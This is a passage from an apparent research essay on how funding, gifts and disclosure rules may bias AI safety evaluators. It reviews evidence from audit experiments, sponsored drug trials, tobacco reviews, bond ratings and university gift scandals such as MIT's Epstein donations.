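Gujarat's plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, but about 30 percent still submitted none in a given year, although some were probably exempt. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were not submitting audits. An AI company that volunteers for evaluation can withdraw much more easily, so stricter evaluations could drive away the companies that most need them.

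### Bias under a fixed fee

Gujarat's auditors probably knew when they were inventing readings, but the experiments Moore and colleagues published in 2010 involved people who were trying to be accurate, or at least had reason to be.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm judged five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. The difference was noticeable even though only this one detail changed, the client was imaginary and no money was at stake. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias."

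Whether these auditors worked out the right accounting before or after judging the company's version made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI evaluators can protect themselves by estimating a model's risks before they read the company's own estimate. The practice takes little effort and may still be worth adopting, but it is no substitute for removing the evaluator's stake.

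The second experiment put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million.

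Some advisers received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates, and even the advisers on a fixed fee were biased. But each arrangement had only about 19 advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Estimates from advisers who never met their clients favored those clients by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other advisers. This difference could be due to chance. The advisers were also overconfident, as 57 percent bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were that close.

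These results suggest that paying evaluators from a pool would not remove all the bias. But the advisers had started out as advocates for one side, so they were more like consultants than evaluators. The experiments better support a narrower rule that people who help an AI company argue its model is safe should not later judge that argument.

### Small gifts

An evaluator that refuses fees may still accept small favors. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) designed an experiment with 356 students in Munich in which a gift could not be a bribe for future business or a signal of quality. The American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017), gives a total of 740 for the version published that year.

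In each of 20 rounds, a student bought one of two products on behalf of another student, the client. The buyer earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens, the experiment's currency, to choose whatever was best for the client. One of the two sellers could either keep a token or give it to the buyer, who would then receive two. The seller made this decision before knowing how good the product was. Sellers never learned which product the buyer chose, and everyone had new partners in the next round, so a buyer had nothing to gain by favoring a generous seller.

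Buyers chose the seller's product 34 percent of the time when gifts were impossible and 68 percent of the time after the seller gave them a gift. In some rounds this product was so much worse that no client wanted it, yet nearly half of the buyers who had received a gift still chose it. Students buying for themselves almost never did that, which suggests that participants felt obliged to return the favor mainly when somebody else paid for it.

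Buyers also punished sellers who chose not to give a gift. When a seller's product was the better one, buyers chose it more than 90 percent of the time if gifts were impossible, but only 56 percent of the time if the seller could have given one and didn't. An AI evaluator could be unfair in the same way to a company that refuses to let it use a model for free.

Most of the buyers knew that the gifts had influenced them. On average they estimated, correctly, that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64 percent of the time, down from 92 percent when gifts were impossible. They thought other buyers had done worse.

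The published article, Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2017), concludes that two common remedies, disclosure and size limits, may be ineffective. Telling clients about the gift and the buyer's choice hardly changed what buyers did. Tripling the size of the gift reduced its effect, from 68 percent of choices to 50 percent, perhaps because buyers expected a gift worth that much to them and felt less grateful for it. Schmidt told the AEA that "for certain domains, we should indeed abolish" such gifts. Giving buyers a share of the client's profits worked better, but clients offered it only 30 percent of the time, and buyers who didn't get the offer favored the gift giver even more.

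The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is the free model use that companies give to evaluators such as METR. The effect is probably much smaller than in the experiment, because several people work on a report and have professional reputations to protect. Also, only one of the two sellers could give a gift in each round of the experiment, and Malmendier and Schmidt thought that gifts from both might cancel out. If every AI company provides free tokens, an evaluator has little reason to favor one company over another, but it may still be too lenient with all of them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by paying for its own tokens, if it can afford to.

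### Disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is easy and often the first remedy people try. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that it can make advice worse. In their experiment, advisers suggested values for a jar of coins to people who earned money for estimating its worth accurately. Some advisers earned more if those people's estimates were too high. Disclosing this conflict led the advisers to exaggerate more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

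Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. They may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have warned their audience, and they may do so to compensate if they expect the audience to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Suppose an evaluator with an undisclosed conflict rates a model's safety 10 points too high, and readers believe it. If the evaluator then discloses the conflict but inflates the rating by 20 points, and readers subtract 8, their estimate is 12 points too high, which is 2 points worse than before the disclosure.

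Readers find it hard to discount a paid evaluator's findings by the right amount. They would need to know how tempting the money was and how much it affected the evaluator's judgment, which the evaluator may not know either. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds that people have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. In one demonstration, people calculated a year from the last three digits of their phone number, and that year strongly influenced their guesses of when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. A reader who has seen an evaluator describe a risk as "1 percent" may likewise stay near that figure despite knowing who paid for the evaluation.

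Later experiments have had mixed results on how serious these problems are. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker are skeptical of the favorable results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine.

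Unlike the coin advisers' disclosures, those of AI evaluators also reach journalists, governments and rival evaluators, who can investigate a suspicious report or pay for a second one. The coin experiment is therefore a poor reason to keep funding secret, though it is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* also summarizes mixed results from laws that require disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic ones. A federal law in 2012 had little effect on average payments, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure might have a similar effect on AI evaluators. Those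 that take a little company money could decide it isn't worth the embarrassment, leaving company-funded work to evaluators that depend heavily on the money.

### Trust in funded research

Disclosure can also harm people whose work is good. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied whether clients trust an adviser less after learning about a referral bonus, even when the adviser's recommendation is good. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found that doctors discounted industry-funded drug trials even when the trials were rigorous.

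The doctors may have been reasonable to discount even rigorous sponsored trials, because a sponsor can publish only those that suit it. For the same reason, readers can reasonably discount a company-funded AI evaluation somewhat, unless they know that the company could not have hidden an unfavorable result.

Discounting company-funded work regardless of its quality, however, gives evaluators less reason to do it well. Suppose better testing would add $300,000 to the cost of an evaluation, and readers will halve their confidence in any report an AI company has paid for, however good the work is. The evaluator gets much less credit for the better testing than an independently funded group would, and may not do it. Doctors have widely accepted signs of a good trial, such as random assignment and a large sample. Readers of AI evaluations have fewer, so they probably rely even more on who paid.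 An evaluator that takes company money can help them by stating in the report that the company could not stop publication.

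## Statistical studies of funded research, credit ratings and company audits

Statistical evidence supports doctors who discount company-funded drug trials. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared thousands of sponsored and independent trials, and others have made similar comparisons for tobacco research, bond ratings and company accounts. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these studies examine real work that someone paid for. But nobody assigned the sponsors at random, so a gap between sponsored and independent work may come from what sponsors choose to fund.

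### Drug and device trials

The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

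Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of independent studies favored a product on each measure, about 64 percent of sponsored studies would find that it worked and 67 percent would reach a favorable conclusion. The evidence on side effects was too limited to be useful, with only four papers and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

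By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were done at least as well as the others. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well researchers randomized patients, concealed the next assignment, followed patients up or reported all their outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality checks cannot explain. A checklist of good testing practice for AI evaluators might miss the same kind of bias.

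*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, relies on the 2017 review's figure for favorable conclusions.

### Why sponsored trials look better

Part of the answer is probably what companies compare their products with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* reviewed 25 trials of a single epilepsy drug, 11 funded by companies and 12 by independent sources, and found a strong association between the funder and the choice of comparison.

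A trial can accurately show that a drug beats a placebo even if the drug is worse than the one doctors already use. An AI company could similarly ask an evaluator how much more dangerous its new model is than its last one. The answer might be "hardly at all" even if both are dangerous.

Sponsored trials could also succeed more often without any bias, because drug companies test products in the laboratory and in small trials, and drop the failures before paying for a large trial. A government funder may be more willing to test drugs that are less likely to work. If the drugs that companies take to large trials had a 65 percent chance of working and the drugs that governments test had a 50 percent chance, sponsored trials would be 1.3 times as likely to succeed, which is close to what Lundh and colleagues found.

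Comparing trials of the same treatment deals with this problem. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, reviews studies that do so. Their preferred measure is the treatment's odds ratio in commercially funded trials divided by its odds ratio in the other trials. A result of 1 means the treatment looks equally good in both groups of trials, and by the usual convention a result below 1 means it looks better in the commercially funded ones.

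The results so far are mixed. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found a ratio of 1.01, or no difference, but companies had funded 88 percent of those trials, leaving few independent ones for comparison. Nejstgaard, Lundh and others have since started a larger project, COMFIT, that combines data from many such studies. A preliminary ratio from its largest data set is 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. At that ratio, if independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of death by 20 percent, commercial trials of the same treatment would find a cut of about 28 percent. That would be a real but modest effect, and the project's main analysis may change the figure.

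### Results and conclusions

A sponsored study can also have the same results as an independent one but describe them differently. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones (risk ratio 0.83).

The clearest example involves meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* describes an earlier study in which the same researchers compared company-supported meta-analyses with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs for the same disease. The results were similar, but the company-supported meta-analyses were less rigorous and more likely to recommend the new drug. This difference doesn't depend on companies choosing to support meta-analyses of more promising drugs, since both groups covered the same drugs.

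*Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* examined a newer kind of meta-analysis that compares several treatments at once. Of the analyses that drug companies funded, 92 percent reached a positive conclusion. Their estimates of benefit were also larger than those in the other analyses, though that difference could have been due to chance. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' financial conflicts are associated with the results of their reviews, but still advise reading the conclusions of reviews by people with such conflicts skeptically.

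A correlation between funding and conclusions is weak evidence that anyone altered data. Fraud would produce that correlation, but so would researchers summarizing sound data generously, or a company picking an easy comparison or not publishing its failures. Readers can't distinguish these causes from the statistics alone.

Most readers of an AI evaluation will see only the summary, and the drug studies suggest that funding is most likely to affect how the summary describes the results. For example, an evaluator might accurately report that a model completed 12 of 40 steps in a simulated cyberattack, then describe the model as either "not yet capable of a full attack" or "already capable of much of one." Publishing the test results alongside the summary lets readers judge for themselves.

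### Reviews of passive smoking

Tobacco research shows how large the gap in conclusions can be. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what the study's hypotheses were. The study classed review authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

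Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors had written 29 of them. After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor that predicted this conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10 percent of unaffiliated reviews called passive smoking harmless, that ratio would imply that about 91 percent of affiliated ones did, or about nine times the share. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end is a very strong association.

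The reviewers all assessed evidence on the same hazard, so the industry could not simply have backed a better product. It could have backed people who already doubted the hazard, which is called industrial selection. This is quite plausible given the definition of affiliation, because a skeptic whom the industry invited to a symposium would count as affiliated even if the invitation did not change their views.

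Internal company documents, rather than statistics, eventually showed outsiders how tobacco companies shaped research. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, about an industry-funded study of secondhand smoke, explains that its analysis was possible only because millions of pages of these documents had become public. Nobody has a comparable archive for AI companies.

### Which questions get studied

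Comparing the conclusions of published studies does not show which studies were never done. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney (2018) searched many fields for evidence of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics and found 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favor questions about things it can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields toward topics that supported the industry's policy and legal positions. The other ten were surveys and interviews, which found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could affect their priorities.

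Fabbri and colleagues also examined research that the food industry sponsored. About 40 percent of the projects dealt with physical inactivity and 10 percent with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. This focus looks like a way to blame obesity on something other than food, but researchers without industry money might also study inactivity more than processed food.

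*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some authors think commercial ties have not significantly distorted academic research. It also criticizes the methods on both sides, because interviews miss any influence that researchers haven't noticed, and studies of direct sponsorship miss researchers who follow an industry's interests without taking its money.

The direct evidence on how funding affects research agendas is less precise than the evidence on conclusions, with no estimate comparable to the 1.27 or 1.34. I still expect funding to affect agendas more than conclusions in AI safety, because a few funders pay for most of the work and can influence what gets studied without anyone distorting a finding.

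### Bond ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and S&P, the two largest, used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the expected fee was larger or because the bond's credit quality was low.

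This is better evidence than most of the medical studies provide. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so the issuer-paid agency cannot have had safer ones. Moody's also serves as a control for any economic changes in 1974 that affected both agencies equally.

It still leaves some doubt about whether the higher ratings were less accurate, because an issuer that pays for a rating may share private information that justifies a better grade. The increase was concentrated in high-fee and low-quality bonds, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since private information may be most useful for risky companies. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team measured the same smokestacks and could show which readings were false.

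The change in who paid also gave issuers more power over the agencies, because issuers could now withhold a fee. The ratings study, like the Gujarat trial, therefore can't separate the effect of paying from the effect of being able to take the business elsewhere.

### Consulting fees and company audits

Companies have long paid their own auditors, so researchers have few audits paid for by anyone else to use as a comparison. Instead, they have studied whether auditors become more lenient when they also sell consulting to the client. US companies had to start disclosing these consulting fees in 2001, which led to a wave of studies with conflicting results.

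*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings, which are accounting choices that managers can use to make profits look better or smoother. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) used a different measure of these adjustments. It found that the earlier result depended on choices in the research design, and it found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised auditors' independence.

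Other studies looked at different signs of leniency. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a company in financial distress might not survive. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. Corrections had no significant link to fees for designing financial systems but some link to fees for unspecified services. They were less common among companies that bought tax services from their auditor.

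The evidence is mixed for good reasons. A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have accounts that are hard to judge, which would make consulting look harmful even if it isn't. An auditor who also handles a client's taxes may understand the business better and catch more mistakes.

More importantly, every auditor in these studies already depended on the client for the audit fee. If that fee creates most of the pressure, adding some consulting income may not change much. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether client payment itself biases audits, and their null results are no reassurance that it doesn't. For an AI evaluator that already depends on company fees, they are at most a reason not to assume that a small consulting contract makes a large difference.

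### Industry ties in AI and technology research

Most statistical studies of AI research have counted ties to companies without testing the effects of those ties. The counts vary widely with how researchers define a tie.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. A tie could be a grant or award, a company-funded PhD or postdoctoral position, or any past job, including an internship or consulting. Among professors whose history they could determine, 84 percent had one. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 97 percent, or 32 of 33.

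People often quote the 97 percent without its denominator, which is 33 AI ethics professors. Abdalla and Abdalla left out another 16 who had too little information online to classify. The true share among all 49 could be anywhere from 65 to 98 percent, and the share among the whole group of 267 professors could be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. These shares are still large, but they include internships from decades ago and come from four elite universities, which are not typical. The data also predate the current AI industry, so they best show how close the field already was to technology companies in 2020.

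Two later studies used narrower definitions and covered far more papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing and counted a paper as conflicted if any author listed a company affiliation. Nearly 28 percent of papers met this definition over the whole period, with a peak of 36 percent in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted only those that acknowledged company funding. The share was 10 percent between 2018 and 2022, and 11 percent in natural language processing.

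In the same field and roughly the same years, the share of papers with industry ties was either about one in ten or more than one in four. Neither figure is wrong, but each method misses some ties. Counting affiliations misses a professor with a Google grant, and counting acknowledged funding can miss a paper by Google's own staff, who may have no funding to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figure as a lower bound because it relies on what authors chose to acknowledge.

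Authors often choose not to disclose conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main professional body for the field does not require them to, though academic journals do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an AI policy article with 17 authors, five of whom had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and several cofounders of companies that future regulation might affect.

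### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most careful study of disclosure is about social media, whose researchers depend on companies for data much as AI evaluators depend on them for models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted a tie if, within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, an author had received funding from one of these companies, worked for it, or collaborated with its employees. That period was three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

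UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that about 49 percent of the papers had at least one author with industry ties, but readers could have learned of such ties from only 20 percent of all the papers. The difference, about 29 percent, is the "nearly one-third" in the headline. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had an author with industry ties.

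Some of these ties are fairly weak. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a Microsoft grant counted even if the paper was about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and his coauthors defend this by arguing that a study of a competitor's product would also warrant disclosure. Their own paper discloses that two of the four belong to a university center that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

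However, the method misses a great deal. For journal editors, the researchers could compare public records with CVs, and the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Public records would also miss unrestricted gifts, shares and most consulting. An AI evaluator that promises to disclose its "funding" could leave these out too, so a disclosure rule should name them.

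Only 21 percent of the authors had a tie, but they appeared on half the papers because the companies supported a small group who published often. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. A third of the editors and about 30 percent of the publicly named reviewers also had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar, and estimated that about 80 percent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate is much less certain than the 49 percent, because few reviewers agree to be named and those who do may be unusual.

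In a small field, the people best qualified to check a company-funded evaluation have often worked with that company, and this may be true of AI safety.

The study compared research topics but did not test whether researchers with industry ties reached findings more favorable to the companies. Industry ties were more common than expected in research on how users share misinformation, and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. In three other areas, including mental health, there was no clear difference. This pattern could arise because companies steer attention from their products toward their users, or because they support researchers who were already interested in users. The paper acknowledges that it can't show which explanation is right.

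*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a finding can depend on the choice of method. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta carried out with outside academics, used a stricter test that adjusted for the number of comparisons. In one of these, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The probability of this result arising by chance was 1.5 percent before the adjustment and 7.6 percent after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. Under the standard used in the well-being research, the same result would have counted as evidence that Facebook changed how people voted.

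The stricter test is good practice, and the people who chose it may not have meant to protect Meta, but findings of harm had to meet a higher standard of evidence than findings of benefit. AI evaluators can avoid this imbalance by setting one standard in advance and applying it to both reassuring and alarming results.

### Testing AI safety evaluations in the same way

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI safety evaluations reach different findings depending on who pays. The closest is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compares what companies and outsiders choose to evaluate on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. It examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders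 covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. These differences in coverage don't show that developers reported false results. The study also excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because they deal with other hazards, such as biosecurity.

Bak-Coleman has mapped the money and staff that connect AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. The map is useful for judging whether members appear independent, but it can't show whether any member's findings were wrong.

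A proper study would first need to classify payers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates evaluations by the developer itself, by contractors it hires, and by third parties without commercial or contractual ties. METR, which receives free tokens, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It would be better to separately record fees, tokens, access and the right to publish, and then see which matter.

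The study would also need evaluations of the same version of the same model for the same hazard. Otherwise it would have a version of the likely-winner problem. A company that is confident in a model may be more willing to invite outsiders to test it, which would make paid evaluations look lenient. But a company might also hire evaluators for the hazards that worry it most, which would make paid evaluations look harsh.

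A study of AI evaluations should use assessors who don't know who wrote or paid for each report, as Barnes and Bero did. The assessors should score the test results and the conclusions separately. Because companies may withhold critical reports, the study would also need the unpublished evaluations, or at least a count of them.

The biggest obstacle is probably sample size. Suppose that 50 percent of independent evaluations were favorable and that company payment raised this to 64 percent, the size of the effect in drug trials. A study would need roughly 200 evaluations of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. There are probably fewer comparable evaluations than that, and ten reports from one evaluator would not count as ten independent observations. A study of a few dozen reports could still detect or rule out an effect as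 large as the one in tobacco research.

Researchers could learn more from fewer reports by following the bond-rating example. When an evaluator starts or stops charging companies, they could compare its reports from before and after the change with those of another evaluator that tested the same models and kept its charging policy the same. This comparison works only if both evaluators keep their old test results and record how each evaluation was paid for, which they could begin doing now.

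## University gift scandals and what the inquiries found

Inquiries into university gifts can show who agreed to take the money and what they knew about the donor, because investigators read the emails and question the people who decided. Statistics can reveal a gap between sponsored and independent research, but not these details. Universities usually order an inquiry only after a scandal, so these cases don't show how often gifts go wrong. They are more useful for tracing how a bad decision was approved.

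The scandals involve two harms. A donor can gain respectability by associating with a university, or can gain influence over what its researchers do, and some donors gained both.

### MIT and Jeffrey Epstein

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a minor for prostitution. After federal authorities arrested him again in 2019, MIT's governing board hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to find out why the university had taken his money. The lawyers interviewed 59 witnesses and collected more than 610,000 emails and other documents. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) put his donations at $850,000, with $750,000 of it given after his conviction. The Media Lab, a research laboratory directed by Joi Ito, received $525,000 of the later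 money, and the engineering professor Seth Lloyd received $225,000. For comparison, MIT raised more than $600 million in donations in its 2019 fiscal year.

MIT had no rule on controversial donors, and its one-page statement of gift principles did not mention them. Its Gift Policy Committee met irregularly and never reviewed Epstein's donations. The committee had considered draft policies in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but its members could not agree on one.

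Epstein used his first gifts after the conviction, two payments of $50,000 in 2012, to test whether MIT would accept his money. He told Lloyd he was sending them "to see if the line jingles." Lloyd gave MIT the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's own. A week later the assistant identified Epstein as the donor, but the official handling the gift didn't recognize his name, and MIT's president, Rafael Reif, signed a routine letter of thanks. In November MIT's fundraising researchers found Epstein's criminal record and entered it in the donor database. Nobody told senior management, and the second payment arrived about two weeks later.

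In June 2013, after Epstein sent Ito an unsolicited $100,000, senior managers first had to decide whether to accept his money. Jeffrey Newton, the head of fundraising, was going to return it, but Ito objected that a much larger gift might follow. Newton, the general counsel Gregory Morgan and the treasurer Israel Ruiz then agreed to keep the money and to accept more, provided that the gifts were anonymous, relatively small and unrestricted. Braceras and colleagues concluded that the three managers acted in good faith and gained nothing personally, but made serious errors of judgment.

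None of the conditions held. Epstein's websites advertised his support for MIT, and a 2014 press release called him an "MIT Financier" and linked him to a project he had not funded. MIT complained about the press release but did not reconsider the arrangement. By December 2014, "relatively small" had come to mean anything under $10 million, a hundred times the size of the gift that had prompted the rule, although Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once.

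The gifts weren't really unrestricted either. Three of them, totaling $300,000, supported the AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. The Media Lab hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidized the cost.

In 2017 Morgan explained that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt that the part of MIT receiving it could still exercise independent judgment. This is a sensible test of dependence, much like the one METR uses for its staff's conflicts of interest. But MIT could not use it to decide whether to associate with a sex offender, and a laboratory that passes it may still employ a researcher whose job depends on one donor.

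### Gifts that came through other people

Epstein also claimed to have arranged anonymous gifts to the Media Lab of $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from Leon Black, a co-founder of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Goodwin Procter could not determine whether this was true, but Newton recalled Ito suggesting that Epstein swap donations with somebody else's foundation to hide the source of the money. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) highlighted this suggestion.

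Emails the US Justice Department released in January 2026 show Epstein's involvement in Black's donation to MIT. In May 2015, the Media Lab's head of fundraising asked Ito to find out through Epstein whether Black wanted to remain anonymous, according to The Tech's *New emails show Epstein’s ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* (2026). That November, MIT administrators told Ito that Black's pledge payment was due by the end of the year and asked how to handle a reminder. Ito forwarded the emails to Epstein, who told him to send the reminder. Black's $5 million was almost six times the total Epstein gave MIT directly.

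The evidence about Gates is weaker. In 2014, one of his advisers told Epstein when a payment would reach MIT. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Gates's representatives that his support had always been "completely independent" of Epstein, but it doesn't prove that Epstein prompted the gift.

Harvard had a stricter rule than MIT but ran into the same problem. Harvard's *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein’s Connections to Harvard* puts his gifts at $9.1 million between 1998 and 2008, with none after his conviction. Harvard's leaders banned further donations from him in 2008, but the ban didn't stop him from arranging gifts from other donors. Between 2011 and 2015, he helped bring in another $7 million from Black, with the knowledge and encouragement of Harvard's fundraising staff, according to a letter to the university from the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin (2026).

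Raskin also alleges that Epstein himself made a series of donations after the ban, which contradicts Harvard's account. Part of the disagreement may be about which gifts count as gifts to Harvard. The Hasty Pudding Institute, whose chair is a major Harvard donor, received at least $375,000 from Epstein between 2013 and 2019, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Epstein Probe Widened*. In 2016 one of his foundations gave money to one headed by the Harvard professor Elisa New, which Harvard did not count as a gift to the university. Harvard Magazine's *Summers Takes Leave Amid Harvard Probe* adds that the 2020 inquiry did not mention Epstein's apparent role in soliciting a donation for New's poetry project at Harvard.

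Epstein continued to benefit from Harvard's prestige after the university refused his money. Between 2010 and 2018, he visited the offices of mathematician Martin Nowak's research program at least 40 times. His publicist asked for a mention on the program's website because a link on Harvard's network would help his image, and Nowak agreed. A gift policy that covers only payments would not have prohibited the visits or the website mention.

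### The London School of Economics and the Gaddafi foundation

Unlike MIT's governing board, which had no say in the Epstein gifts, the governing council of the London School of Economics (LSE) approved a gift that proved disastrous. The donor was a charity run by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's dictator, who had recently earned a PhD at LSE. The charity pledged £1.5 million in five equal annual payments, and LSE had received the first £300,000 when an uprising began in Libya in 2011. LSE also had a £2.2 million contract to train Libyan civil servants, according to BBC News' *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*.

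The school's director, Howard Davies, resigned that March, and LSE appointed Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, to investigate. Woolf found that the gift went to the council for approval when checks on the donor were "at best, embryonic," and that the money may have come from bribes paid to Saif Gaddafi, as *Gaddafi donation to LSE may have come from bribes, inquiry finds* (2011) reported. The council was the school's highest body, but its vote was a weak safeguard because its members did not know where the money came from.

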